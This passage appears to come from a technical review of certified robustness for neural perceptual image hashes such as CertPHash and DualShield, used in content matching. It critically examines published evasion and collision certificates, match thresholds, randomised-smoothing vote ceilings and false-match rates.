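Beyond the training radius, the share of images with certificates varies widely between networks. The COCO network trained at l2 0.05 still has certificates for 98.46% of images at four times that radius, while the MNIST network trained at the same l2 radius drops from 100% to zero when the verification radius doubles. In l-infinity, the MNIST network trained at 2/255 has certificates for 91.68% of images at 4/255 and for none at 8/255. The network for explicit pictures trained at 1/255 still has certificates for 98.25% at 8/255.

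Such a collapse can result from a small change in the bounds, because the rate depends only on whether each image's bound is above or below the threshold. If the bounds for all the digit images lie between 85 and 89, the rate at a threshold of 90 is 100%, but it falls to zero if a slightly larger radius moves them to between 91 and 95. Handwritten digits resemble one another much more than photographs do, so their bounds may well lie close together and cross the threshold at nearly the same radius. Testing this conjecture would require the bounds themselves, but Yang and colleagues publish only the rates.

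They attribute the better results on COCO to its more complex images, the deeper network, and PhotoDNA's numeric output, which they consider harder to change than PDQ's bits. Any of these could be right, but the tables can't separate the causes because the experiments on the two datasets differ in all of these respects, as well as in match threshold and image size. The l2 test is also harder for the digits, since the same radius allows more change per value in a smaller image.

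The training radius thus matters most when an evaluator is unsure which verification radius to use. Training at 8/255 allows all but ten MNIST images to be certified at every l-infinity radius in the grid, along with all the COCO images. Training at 1/255 loses a fifth of the COCO certificates and all of the MNIST certificates at a verification radius of 8/255.

### Why the two grids give similar rates

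The l-infinity grid allows much larger pixel changes than the l2 grid. On a COCO thumbnail, an l-infinity radius of 1/255 allows an RMS change nearly nine times as large as an l2 radius of 0.05, and 8/255 allows one about 17 times as large as 0.2. Yet on both grids, the ordinary COCO network goes from nearly full certification at the first radius to almost none at the third.

This supports the conjecture that Yang and colleagues chose both grids to span the range in which an ordinary COCO network stops being certifiable. The grids don't span that range for MNIST, where the ordinary network has almost no certificates even at the smallest radius in either norm.

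The rules for linear functions suggest why such different radii could be equally hard to certify. In an idealised hash where each of the 144 numbers is an equally weighted sum over its own patch of about 85 pixel values, the l1 norm of each number's weights is about √85, or 9.2, times their l2 norm. Each number can therefore change as much at an l-infinity radius of 1/255 as at an l2 radius of 9.2/255, or 0.036. These two radii are equally hard to certify for a verifier that bounds the numbers one by one and adds up the results, and 0.036 is not far from 0.05.

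In l2, however, that verifier's bound is too high, because it applies the full radius to each of the 144 patches, although they have to share it. The worst perturbation splits the radius evenly, which leaves each patch with a twelfth of it, so the true total is a twelfth of the verifier's bound. The l2 radius that does as much damage as an l-infinity radius of 1/255 is therefore twelve times 0.036, or about 0.43. The verifier doesn't make this overestimate in l-infinity, because changing one patch doesn't limit how much another can change.

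Real hash networks are neither linear nor neatly divided into patches, so the factor of twelve is only an illustration. But the check that Yang and colleagues describe, which computes the distance from the range of each output, can overestimate the distance in the same way. The l2 grid may be small partly because l2 bounds on a hash of many numbers are loose, and the ordinary network may be safe well beyond the largest l2 radius certified for it. A verifier could reduce the overestimate by bounding the total distance directly instead of bounding each output separately.

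### What the match threshold changes

The check ends by comparing the bound with the match threshold, so a more lenient threshold gives a larger certified radius for the same network. In the two-pixel example, the linear bound is twice the radius, at least while the ReLUs don't clip any values. Raising the threshold from 4 to 10 therefore raises the certified radius from 2 to 5 grey levels.

The certificates in *CertPHash* depend on thresholds of 1,800 for the PhotoDNA networks and 90 for the PDQ networks. The NeuralHash threshold of 20 does not apply to the two tables, because none of their networks imitates NeuralHash.

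A threshold of 90 is generous for PDQ. It is three times the limit of 30 that *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) cites from PDQ's developers, and 70% of the average distance between unrelated images.

A proof for a threshold of 90 doesn't cover a platform that uses 30, because a perturbation could move the hash by 60, which is consistent with the proof but would prevent a match at 30. Yang and colleagues report no evasion rates at 30, and they vary the threshold only in their collision test.

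If the bound grows in proportion to the radius, cutting the threshold to a third also cuts every image's certified radius to a third. The MNIST network trained at 1/255 has no certificates at 8/255 with a threshold of 90, so with a threshold of 30 it would have none at 2.7/255. Its published rate at 2/255 is 100%. With the network trained at 8/255, nearly every digit would keep a certificate at 2.7/255, and perhaps at much larger radii, depending on how far below 90 the network's bounds already are. Real bounds need not grow proportionally, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the effect.

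Platforms have practical reasons to use a threshold above 30. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. At a threshold of 30, 99.96% of images matched after conversion to another file format, but just over half were missed after the researchers added a large opaque logo. Cropping less than 5% of a picture was enough to push its hash distance past 30. A platform that wants to catch such copies has to raise the threshold, which also improves its certificates but makes false matches more likely.

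PhotoDNA has no published threshold recommendation to compare with 1,800. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, which evaluates the algorithm in normal use, deliberately leaves the choice of threshold to others.

PDQ's hash consists of zeros and ones, but the PDQ networks output real numbers. Yang and colleagues describe a bound on the sum of the changes in those outputs and mention no step that rounds them to bits. Moving an output from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 0.02 to the sum, but changes the rounded bit from 0 to 1. In the extreme case, all 256 outputs could move this way, which would flip every bit of the rounded hash with a total change of only about 5.

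A platform that stores rounded hashes would need a certificate for the bits, which the verifier can derive from the same output ranges. A bit can flip only if its output range reaches 0.5, so the number of such bits is an upper bound on the Hamming distance. If that number is at most Δ, the match is certain.

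## Certifying an l2 radius by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the whole matcher, including any resizing and rounding to bits, as a black box that outputs "match" or "no match". Bound propagation, by contrast, has to follow an image through every layer of the hash network, and it works well only if training has kept the bounds small. The smoothing certificate is based on how consistently the matcher gives the same output when random noise is added to the image, so it applies to a majority vote over noisy copies, not to the matcher's output for the image itself.

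### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues worked out the method for image classifiers. A match decision is a classifier with two classes, so the same steps apply.

The platform adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel value of the uploaded image, then hashes the noisy copy and checks whether it matches. It repeats this with fresh noise each time and returns the more frequent answer.

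A certificate also needs the true vote share, which is the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning answer. Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator takes N votes and calculates a lower bound p that holds with a chosen confidence. A separate, smaller batch of votes decides beforehand which answer to certify. If p is above one half, the certified l2 radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

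Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. With σ = 0.10, a lower bound of 84.1% therefore gives a radius of 0.1, and one of 97.7% gives 0.2.

### Why Gaussian noise gives an l2 certificate

The evaluator knows only that the noisy copies match with probability at least p, so the certificate has to hold for every network that meets this condition. Cohen and colleagues show that, for a perturbation δ with l2 norm r, the worst such network divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Only images on the near side of the boundary match.

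Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the near side, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. The perturbation moves the image a distance r towards it, which reduces the vote share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

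Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the distance to the worst boundary is the same whichever way δ points. The certified images therefore fill a sphere, the shape an l2 radius describes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R can't be increased without information beyond the vote shares, because for any perturbation longer than R, there is a network with the same vote shares whose majority changes.

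### What the confidence level means

With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large for a given image. This error arises from the random noise the evaluator draws. If the lower bound on the vote share is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes the majority, so the 0.1% is not the share of perturbations that succeed.

That majority is taken over infinitely many noisy copies, but a platform has to decide from a limited number. If p is 99.86% and σ is 0.10, a perturbation of 0.2 leaves at least 84% of the votes for a match, but one of 0.29 may leave only 54%. At 54%, a small sample could produce the wrong majority. Cohen and colleagues let their classifier abstain when the vote is close, and warn that an adversary could force it to abstain often with a perturbation just inside the radius.

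### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* (August 2026) applies smoothing to eight neural-network hashes without retraining them. Its method, DualShield, adds independent noise to the uploaded image and the stored reference image before comparing their hashes.

The proof treats the two images as one list of pixel values. The adversary can change only the uploaded half, so the perturbation is zero in the other half and its l2 norm stays the same. The formula for R does not contain the number of pixel values, so doubling the list does not by itself reduce R. Adding noise to both images can still lose votes, because two noisy images tend to differ more than one noisy and one clean image.

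DualShield also "hardens" the reference image before the platform publishes it. Over 200 small steps, it changes each pixel value by a total of up to 16 grey levels, so that noisy copies match the reference more reliably while unrelated images still don't match. Hardening can raise the vote share and therefore the certified radius, but it is not part of the proof.

The tests used 300 pairs of images per hash, 100 each from ImageNet, COCO and AI-generated pictures. All images were 512×512 in colour, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise had σ = 0.10, or 25.5 grey levels. For each pair, the answer came from 100 votes and the lower bound from another 5,000, with α = 0.001. C-PDNA and C-PDQ in the table are *CertPHash* networks that imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ.

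| Hash | Mean radius, smoothing only | Mean radius with hardening | CNER at 0.1, smoothing only | CNER at 0.2, smoothing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.1685 | 0.2987 | 63.7% | 51.3% |
| DINOHash | 0.2688 | 0.2993 | 93.3% | 88.7% |
| HybridHash | 0.2773 | 0.2993 | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| SSCD | 0.2151 | 0.2993 | 75.3% | 69.0% |
| SimDINO | 0.2182 | 0.2993 | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 0.2655 | 0.2993 | 92.7% | 86.3% |
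| C-PDNA | 0.2993 | 0.2993 | 100% | 100% |
| C-PDQ | 0.2993 | 0.2993 | 100% | 100% |

The mean radius over all eight hashes is 0.252 with smoothing only and 0.299 with hardening. With hardening, every hash has a certified no-evasion rate (CNER) of 100% at both 0.1 and 0.2.

DualShield assumes that the adversary can obtain only the hardened image. This may be realistic for a photographer's new picture, but not for a known illegal image already in circulation. The smoothing-only results are therefore the safer guide for CSAM matching, and they leave 36% of NeuralHash's pairs without a certificate even at 0.1.

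Smoothing also requires a platform to store more than the one hash per known image that ordinary matching needs. DualShield needs the reference image itself, or at least hashes of many noisy copies of it. This is a serious obstacle when the reference images are illegal to hold and most platforms receive only their hashes.

### Why seven hashes have the same radius

Seven of the eight hashes, which use very different networks, have a mean radius of exactly 0.2993 after hardening because this value comes from the sampling settings.

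Suppose all N votes say "match". The true share could still be slightly below 100%. If it is q, the chance of N matching votes in a row is q^N. The evaluator can rule out q only if this chance is below α, so the best possible lower bound is α^(1/N), and the largest possible radius is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

If all 5,000 votes are matches and α = 0.001, the lower bound on the match probability is 0.99862, so about one noisy copy in 724 could still fail to match. Φ⁻¹(0.99862) is 2.993, and multiplying it by σ = 0.10 gives a certified l2 radius of 0.2993.

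No hash can score higher at these settings, however robust it is. One dissenting vote lowers a pair's radius to about 0.290. The mean of 300 pairs rounds to 0.2993 only if at least 298 of them had a unanimous vote. NeuralHash's mean of 0.2987 would result if about 20 of its 300 pairs had one dissenting vote each.

Cohen and colleagues describe this ceiling as a "hard upper limit" and point out that it makes their certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at a certain radius. In DualShield's results, the ceiling hides any differences between the hardened hashes. The figure of 0.2993 means that each of the seven reached the limit of the test, so it can't be used to rank them.

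The smoothing-only column does separate six of the hashes, at least by how well they tolerate this noise at this threshold. C-PDNA and C-PDQ reach the ceiling even without hardening, but C-PDQ's result doesn't count in its favour because it also matched every pair of unrelated images in the same study.

The ceiling set by the number of votes can be well below the exact radius. For example, the average-brightness hash of a mid-grey 28×28 image has an exact certified l2 radius of about 0.55 at a match threshold of 5 grey levels. Adding noise with σ = 0.10 to the uploaded image moves the average by only about 0.9 grey levels, so practically every copy matches. Smoothing would certify a radius of about 0.54 with the exact vote share, but it certifies 0.2993 with 5,000 votes.

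The ceiling rises slowly with the number of votes:

| Votes | Largest radius at σ = 0.10 | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.246 | 0.616 |
| 5,000 | 0.299 | 0.748 |
| 10,000 | 0.320 | 0.800 |
| 100,000 | 0.381 | 0.953 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.435 | 1.087 |

Going from 5,000 to 100,000 votes takes twenty times as much computation and raises the largest certifiable radius by 27%. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.10 would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for 100,000 votes on one graphics card. Yang and colleagues mention the computation required when they compare smoothing with bound propagation, which needs no repeated sampling.

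DualShield's α applies to each pair separately, so the chance that at least one of 300 radii is too large could be as high as 26%. Dividing α by 300 gives 99.9% confidence in all 300 at once, but lowers the ceiling on the certified radius from 0.299 to 0.280.

### What more noise costs

Raising σ lifts the ceiling with much less computation, because the ceiling is proportional to σ. But the certified radius also depends on the vote share, which tends to fall as σ rises because noisier copies are less likely to match.

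The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the trade-off for classifiers:

| σ | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at 3.0 |

These networks had been trained on images with the same amount of noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DualShield's main attraction is that it works with existing hashes, which may not have been trained on noisy images. It therefore has less room to raise σ than a system that can retrain its network.

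Noise can also make a hash worse at recognising ordinary copies. The original NeuralHash missed no copies cropped to 90% of their width and height or rotated by two degrees. With smoothing at σ = 0.10, it missed 24.5% of the cropped copies and 21.8% of the rotated ones. These edits already move the hash part of the way to the match threshold, and the noise can move it past.

Large images stay recognisable under more noise than small ones. Cohen and colleagues show the same picture at 56×56 and 224×224 pixels with noise of σ = 0.5, and the larger version is much easier to recognise. If a hash shrinks a 512×512 image to 64×64 by averaging blocks, noise of 25.5 grey levels (σ = 0.10) falls to about 3.2 on the thumbnail. Such a hash might still work at a much larger σ than 0.10, but an evaluator would have to test this for each hash.

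### What a radius of 0.2993 allows

A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, whose square root is about 887. Dividing the certified radius of 0.2993 by 887 and multiplying by 255 gives an RMS change of 0.086 grey levels. If the pixel values stay whole numbers, at most 5,825 of them can change by one level within this radius, which is 0.7% of the total. The rounding error in a freshly resized image of this size typically has an l2 norm of about 1.0, more than three times the certified radius.

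DualShield's l2 radius of 0.2993 is numerically larger than the top l2 radius of 0.2 in *CertPHash*, but it therefore allows less than a fifth as much RMS change per value. On a 64×64 thumbnail, the same RMS change as DualShield's would give an l2 radius of 0.037, which is below the smallest radius in the *CertPHash* grid.

Hardening may change every pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, but the proof then covers only changes that average less than a tenth of a level. The hardened images are not always close to the originals. Their mean SSIM is 0.987 for C-PDQ but only 0.700 for DINOHash.

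### Limits on l-infinity certificates

An l2 certificate of radius R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For DualShield this is 0.086/255, less than a tenth of the smallest l-infinity radius in *CertPHash*.

No calculation from the same votes can certify a larger cube. The corners of such a cube would lie outside the sphere, and by the result of Cohen and colleagues, some network with the same vote shares would fail there.

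Covering an l-infinity radius of 1/255 at 512×512 requires an l2 radius of about 3.48. With 5,000 votes, certifying that radius requires σ = 1.16, a noise standard deviation of 296 grey levels, which is more than the range from black to white. Covering 8/255 would require a σ eight times as large.

The same problem arises with other kinds of noise. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is independent and has standard deviation s, but is not necessarily Gaussian, and a matcher accepts an image if its average brightness has risen by less than ε/2. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to s/√d, but brightening every pixel by ε still raises the average by ε.

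If s/√d is much smaller than ε, nearly all noisy copies match before the brightening and almost none match afterwards. A certificate based only on vote shares must hold for such a matcher, so it can't cover an l-infinity radius of ε unless s grows roughly in proportion to ε√d. Correlated noise doesn't help, because there is always some pattern of raising and lowering pixels by ε along which the noise cancels at least as well as independent noise would, and a matcher could respond to that pattern instead of average brightness.

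This limit applies to certificates that use no information about the network. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues judged the l-infinity results of smoothing and several bound-based methods unsatisfactory, and instead used networks that cannot magnify an l-infinity perturbation. The gap between the two largest outputs of such a network gives the certificate after a single forward pass, without added noise.

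For a hash, it may help to add the noise after shrinking the image. At 64×64, an l2 radius of 0.2993 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.69/255, eight times the value at 512×512. If the hash shrinks the image by averaging blocks, the same l-infinity radius also holds for the original image. But fewer copies may match, because adding noise with σ = 0.10 to the thumbnail leaves it with eight times as much noise as adding it to the 512×512 image before shrinking.

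### Comparison with the bounds from CROWN

C-PDNA and C-PDQ can be certified without smoothing, because CROWN can propagate bounds through them. *Double Down on Defense* reports mean CROWN radii of 0.2968 for C-PDNA and 0.1282 for C-PDQ, and concludes that DualShield maintains the radius for C-PDNA and improves it for C-PDQ. Whether that conclusion is right depends on the image size at which the CROWN radii were measured.

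The supplement gives the radii in "normalized-input coordinates" and says that all images were resized to 512×512, with values from 0 to 1. It doesn't state the input size of the two *CertPHash* networks. Yang and colleagues built their photograph networks for 64×64 thumbnails and trained their PDQ networks on 28×28 images of digits. The supplement doesn't explain how C-PDQ was adapted to photographs.

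If the CROWN radii are for 64×64 thumbnails made by block averaging, they have to be multiplied by 8 to apply to the 512×512 image. C-PDNA's radius would then be 2.37 and C-PDQ's 1.03, both well above DualShield's 0.2993. DualShield's radius would be less than a third of C-PDQ's, not larger as reported. If the CROWN radii are for 512×512 images, the published comparison needs no correction for image size. "Normalized" might also mean that the pixel values were standardised, which would change the conversion again.

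The CROWN search may also have capped the radius. The supplement mentions no cap, but the C-PDNA results are consistent with one at 0.3. Of the 300 pairs, 295 had a certificate at 0.2, four had one only at 0.1, and one had neither. If the search stopped at 0.3 for all 295, the mean would lie between 0.296 and 0.298, and the reported mean is 0.2968. Uncapped radii spread around 0.3 could produce the same mean, so this evidence is only circumstantial. A cap at 0.3 would not have affected C-PDQ, which had no certificates at 0.2.

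The match thresholds may also differ from those in *CertPHash*. DualShield's tests accept a match if at most 20% of the bits differ, which is 51 bits for a 256-bit PDQ hash, whereas Yang and colleagues allow a distance of 90. The supplement does not explain how differing bits are counted for C-PDNA, whose output is a list of 144 numbers.

Even with the same image size and threshold, the two certificates would guarantee different things. CROWN's holds with certainty for a single comparison of two hashes, while DualShield's holds with 99.9% confidence per pair, and only if the platform decides by a vote over noisy copies.

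## Collisions and the cost of a larger radius

A hash that gives every image the same code has a certified no-evasion rate (CNER) of 100% at every radius and in every norm, but it is useless as a filter because it matches every harmless image to every illegal one.

Evasion results therefore mean little without a measure of how well the hash keeps different images apart. Limiting how far a perturbation can move the hash helps prevent collisions. In PDQ, for example, the codes of unrelated images differ in about 128 bits. At a match threshold of 90, evasion is impossible if a perturbation moves the code by at most 90 bits. An average unrelated image stays a non-match if a perturbation moves its code by less than 38 bits, since 128 − 38 = 90.

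The conflict arises in training, because one easy way to make hashes move less is to make them all more alike. A simplified model of a single PDQ bit shows when this pays off. Suppose the network outputs exactly the 0 or 1 that PDQ gives, and a perturbation within the radius can move this output by up to W. Now multiply the output's distance from 0.5 by a factor s between 0 and 1, which shrinks the movement by the same factor. The worst error for this bit is

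(1 − s)/2 + sW = 0.5 + s(W − 0.5)

With W = 0.1, the full output (s = 1) has a worst error of 0.1 and a constant output of 0.5 (s = 0) has an error of 0.5, so training favors the full output. If a larger radius raises W to 0.8, the constant output has the smaller error, so training favors it instead, and the bit no longer distinguishes between images. A larger radius makes this collapse more likely but not inevitable, because a real network may find features for the bit that change less under perturbation.

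### The collision loss

Yang and colleagues counter the collapse with a collision loss. For pairs of different images in a training batch, the verifier computes a lower bound L on the distance between their hashes under the worst perturbation:

L ≤ average over pairs of min ‖f(T(xᵢ) + δ) − f(T(xⱼ) + δ)‖₁, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

collision loss = max(0, Δ − L)

At a threshold of 90, a bound of 70 gives a loss of 20, while bounds of 110 and 200 both give zero, so the loss pushes hashes apart only until the bound reaches the match threshold. Training adds this loss to the evasion loss with a weight λ, which is 1 by default.

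The formula averages over pairs before it compares the result with the threshold. Two pairs with bounds of 20 and 200 average 110, so the formula applies no penalty even though the first pair may collide. The text describes a penalty for any pair that comes too close, so the code may apply the threshold to each pair separately.

The formula also adds the same δ to both images, but an adversary changes only one. In a linear hash, a shared perturbation cancels out, so the minimum is the distance between the unperturbed hashes. A verifier that computes a separate output range for each image avoids this problem, and its bound holds even if both images change independently.

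An experiment that varied the weight of the loss, λ, shows that the loss is needed. Without it (λ = 0), COCO networks had a high rate of false matches between different images. A weight of 0.1 was enough to lower the rate. At a weight of 10, the networks recognised slightly fewer edited copies, especially vertically flipped ones.

### The collision check

After training, Yang and colleagues check for collisions by working backwards from the hashes:

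1. For each test image, they take all hashes within the match threshold of its own hash.
2. The verifier encloses all inputs that could produce one of these hashes. The enclosure may be larger than the true set of inputs, but never smaller.
3. They compare the enclosures of images that do not match to begin with. If two enclosures overlap, the images count as a potential collision.

The certified no-collision rate (CNCR) is the share of test images without such an overlap. This calculation is so demanding that they ran it only on MNIST, with a four-layer network that imitates PDQ:

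| Network | Training radius | CNCR at threshold 1 | CNCR at threshold 20 | CNCR at threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasePHash | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPHash | 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CertPHash | 8/255 | 98.25% | 95.72% | 95.41% |

They attribute the zeros to loose bounds, so these rates do not show that the comparison networks produce collisions. For the certified network, 459 of the 10,000 test digits lack a certificate at a threshold of 90.

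In *CertPHash*, 8/255 is the training radius, but the introduction gives the 95% rate alongside "∥δ∥∞ ≤ 8/255", which makes the rate look like a guarantee for perturbations of that size. The check searches for matching inputs within 96 grey levels of each test image and has no perturbation radius of its own. For a black background pixel, the search covers values from 0 to 96.

### What a lack of overlap proves

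If two enclosures do not overlap, no input inside the searched areas matches both images at once, but a perturbation could still cause a collision. Suppose a hash is the brightness of a single pixel, the match threshold is 20, and two images have the values 60 and 180. Values from 40 to 80 match the darker image and values from 160 to 200 match the brighter one, so the ranges do not overlap. However, darkening the brighter image by 100 levels gives 80, which matches the darker one.

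A no-evasion certificate rules out a collision between the two images up to its radius. If no change of up to 20 levels can break the brighter image's match with its original, every copy changed within that limit has a value between 160 and 200, so it can't match the darker image.

This argument requires the complete set of inputs that match the darker image, however far away they are, but the MNIST check covers only those within 96 grey levels. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), two MNIST digits with different labels differ by at least about 188 levels in some pixel. Changing one of them by up to 8 levels still leaves a difference of at least about 180 levels in that pixel, far outside the search area. The CNCR of 95.41% therefore does not prove that a perturbation within 8/255 can't make one digit match another.

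Pairs of hashes more than 2Δ apart don't need the search. If the no-evasion certificate guarantees that a perturbed hash stays within Δ of its original, the perturbed hash also stays more than Δ from the other image's hash. At a threshold of Δ = 90, the original hashes must be more than 180 bits apart, and few pairs of unrelated PDQ hashes are.

The search limit may also inflate the rates. Two search areas can overlap only if the images differ by at most 192 levels in every pixel, which probably excludes most pairs of digits regardless of the network. But the comparison networks would benefit from this too, and they score 0%. The check may count an image as a failure whenever the verifier can't tighten its bounds, which would explain the 0%, but *CertPHash* does not describe the counting in enough detail to tell.

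The check also leaves out pairs whose unperturbed hashes already match. A constant hash would make every pair match, leaving none to check, so it would have a perfect CNCR as well as a perfect CNER. Neither rate measures whether a network can still tell images apart, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many pairs of digits they excluded at each threshold.

Finally, the result covers only collisions among the test digits. A platform's users upload new pictures, which nobody can check for collisions in advance.

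### Collision rates by radius

Attack tests show how large a perturbation must be before collisions become common, though a stronger attack might need a smaller one. In the test closest to content moderation, Yang and colleagues tried to make 6,000 celebrity portraits match the hashes of 6,000 sexually explicit pictures. They used networks that imitate PhotoDNA and measured perturbation sizes as l-infinity radii.

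| Training radius | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.00% | 0.04% | 2.15% | 44.28% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 21.28% |

There are almost no collisions up to 8/255, where the usual grid ends, but they become common between 16/255 and 32/255. An evaluation that stopped at 8/255 would have found almost no difference between the two networks. Yang and colleagues write that the networks tolerate perturbations up to 32 times the training radius, but at that size 44.28% of the portraits collided with an explicit picture.

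Each portrait's target was the explicit picture with the closest hash. A larger database is likely to contain closer targets, so these rates could be higher on a platform with millions of stored hashes. Beach photographs and medical images may also be harder than portraits to tell from explicit pictures.

Two further tests limited the perturbation's l2 norm, with the limit raised until collisions were easy to produce on the ordinary network. The table adds the RMS change, calculated for 64×64 colour images and 28×28 digits.

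| Images | Network | Training radius | Collision rate | Mean l2 norm | RMS change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | BasePHash | none | 89.75% | 10.853 | 25.0 |
| COCO | AdvPHash | 8/255 | 21.73% | 10.329 | 23.8 |
| COCO | CertPHash | 1/255 | 37.48% | 10.841 | 24.9 |
| COCO | CertPHash | 2/255 | 27.36% | 10.616 | 24.4 |
| COCO | CertPHash | 8/255 | 18.69% | 10.742 | 24.7 |
| MNIST | BasePHash | none | 100.00% | 0.727 | 6.6 |
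| MNIST | AdvPHash | 8/255 | 56.99% | 0.710 | 6.5 |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 1/255 | 42.56% | 0.727 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 4/255 | 42.06% | 0.725 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 8/255 | 21.36% | 0.726 | 6.6 |

The l2 norms on COCO are about 15 times those on MNIST, mostly because COCO images are larger. The change per pixel value is less than four times as large on COCO.

On COCO, collisions on the ordinary network required perturbations with almost three times the l2 norm of those for evasions (10.853 against 3.713). On MNIST, they required about a third of the evasion norm (0.727 against 2.256), even though the test used only pairs of different digits. Yang and colleagues explain that photographs are diverse, so giving one the hash of another takes a large change, while digits already look alike. The largest l2 radius in the grid, 0.2, is more than a quarter of the collision distance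 on MNIST but less than a fiftieth of it on COCO.

The MNIST network trained at 8/255 has a CNCR of 95.41%, yet 21.36% of the attacks on it produced a collision. The largest pixel change averaged about 13 grey levels, well within the 96 levels that the CNCR check searches. The two results are compatible because the check searches for inputs that match both images, while an attack succeeds by matching only the target.

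In these tests, a larger training radius reduced both collisions and evasions. Any drawback should show up on unperturbed images.

### False matches between unperturbed images

Yang and colleagues tested whether a larger training radius causes more false matches. They trained COCO networks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and compared photographs with edited versions of other photographs. The false match rate stayed near zero, with a slight increase at 4/255 and 8/255. The average ROC-AUC of the networks for explicit pictures also changed little, from 0.914 at a training radius of 1/255 to 0.911 at 8/255. ROC-AUC here is the probability that a random pair of copies has a smaller hash distance than a random pair of different images.

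Neither measure uses the deployed match threshold. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the distances, and the false match rate uses the cut-off that suited each network best. Suppose copies are 5 to 10 bits apart and unrelated images are 40 to 60 bits apart. The ROC-AUC is then 1, and a cut-off of 20 gives no false matches, but at a threshold of 90 every image matches every other. If a larger training radius pulled all hashes closer together in this way, the experiment would not detect it.

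The same experiments show a sign of the trade-off as the number of everyday edits applied to each training image increases. The false match rate was zero with up to two edits and rose to between 4% and 10% with up to five. Yang and colleagues suggest that so many edits make the outputs too similar, and that the collision loss might need more weight.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash* (2026), measured how much use a hash makes of its bits. If pⱼ is the share of images for which bit j is 1, the average entropy per bit is

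H = −(1/L) Σ [pⱼ log₂ pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) log₂(1 − pⱼ)]

where L here stands for the number of bits. A bit that is 1 for half the images has an entropy of 1, and a bit that never changes has an entropy of 0. On 1,000 COCO photographs, they found these values:

| Hash | Entropy per bit |
|---|---|
| PDQ | 1.00 |
| CertPHash version of PDQ, label 2 | 0.50 |
| CertPHash version of PDQ, label 8 | 0.43 |

The labels almost certainly stand for training radii of 2/255 and 8/255, because Yang and colleagues name their networks the same way in their appendix.

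The entropy also limits how far apart the hashes can be on average. Two random images differ in bit j with probability 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is never more than half the bit's entropy. With 256 bits, two photographs therefore differ on average in at most 64 bits if the average entropy per bit is 0.50, and in at most 55 if it is 0.43. These averages could be as low as 50 and 41, depending on how evenly the entropy is spread over the bits. All four values are far below the PDQ threshold of 90, so two unrelated photographs an average distance apart would match.

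High entropy would not prove the opposite. If all 256 bits were copies of one evenly split bit, the entropy would be 1, but the hash could sort images into only two groups.

*Double Down on Defense* counted false matches among 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures drawn from 100 ImageNet images. C-PDQ, the CertPHash version of PDQ, matched 100% of the pairs, and C-PDNA, the CertPHash version of PhotoDNA, matched 5.9%. None of the other six hashes matched more than 0.15%. Adding DualShield barely changed the rates for C-PDQ and C-PDNA.

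The test's threshold of 51 bits is stricter than the 90 bits used in *CertPHash*, so the same pairs would also match at 90. C-PDQ's perfect record on cropped, rotated and compressed copies in the same study is therefore not evidence of robustness.

C-PDQ's hashes of the unperturbed photographs were all within 51 bits of each other, but it is not a constant hash. Without DualShield, attacks with an l2 limit of 40 on the 512×512 images achieved evasion in 84.7% of cases, so C-PDQ's output can change by more than 51 bits.

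### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in more than their conclusions:

| Measurement | Hash imitated | Training images | Test images | Match threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches by training radius | PhotoDNA | COCO, 64×64 | COCO, 64×64 | best cut-off for each network | near zero |
| CNCR | PDQ | MNIST, 28×28 | MNIST, 28×28 | 1, 20 and 90 | 95.41% to 98.25% |
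| Entropy per bit | PDQ | not stated | COCO, network input size not stated | none | 0.50 and 0.43 |
| Unrelated pairs, C-PDQ | PDQ | not stated | ImageNet, resized to 512×512 | 20% of bits | 100% match |
| Unrelated pairs, C-PDNA | PhotoDNA | not stated | ImageNet, resized to 512×512 | 20% of bits | 5.9% match |

The reassuring result on false matches comes from networks that imitate PhotoDNA, while the worst results come from networks that imitate PDQ. *CertPHash* trained its PDQ networks only on handwritten digits, which are white strokes on a black background. If Jiang and colleagues and the DualShield study used those networks, they tested them on photographs. Such a network could separate digits well and still give most photographs similar codes.

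This is probably the main reason for the disagreement, but the published code can be adapted to other images, so either group could have trained a new PDQ network on photographs. In that case, the low entropy and the false matches would be strong evidence that certified training had damaged the hash. The two studies also share several authors and may have tested the same network, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

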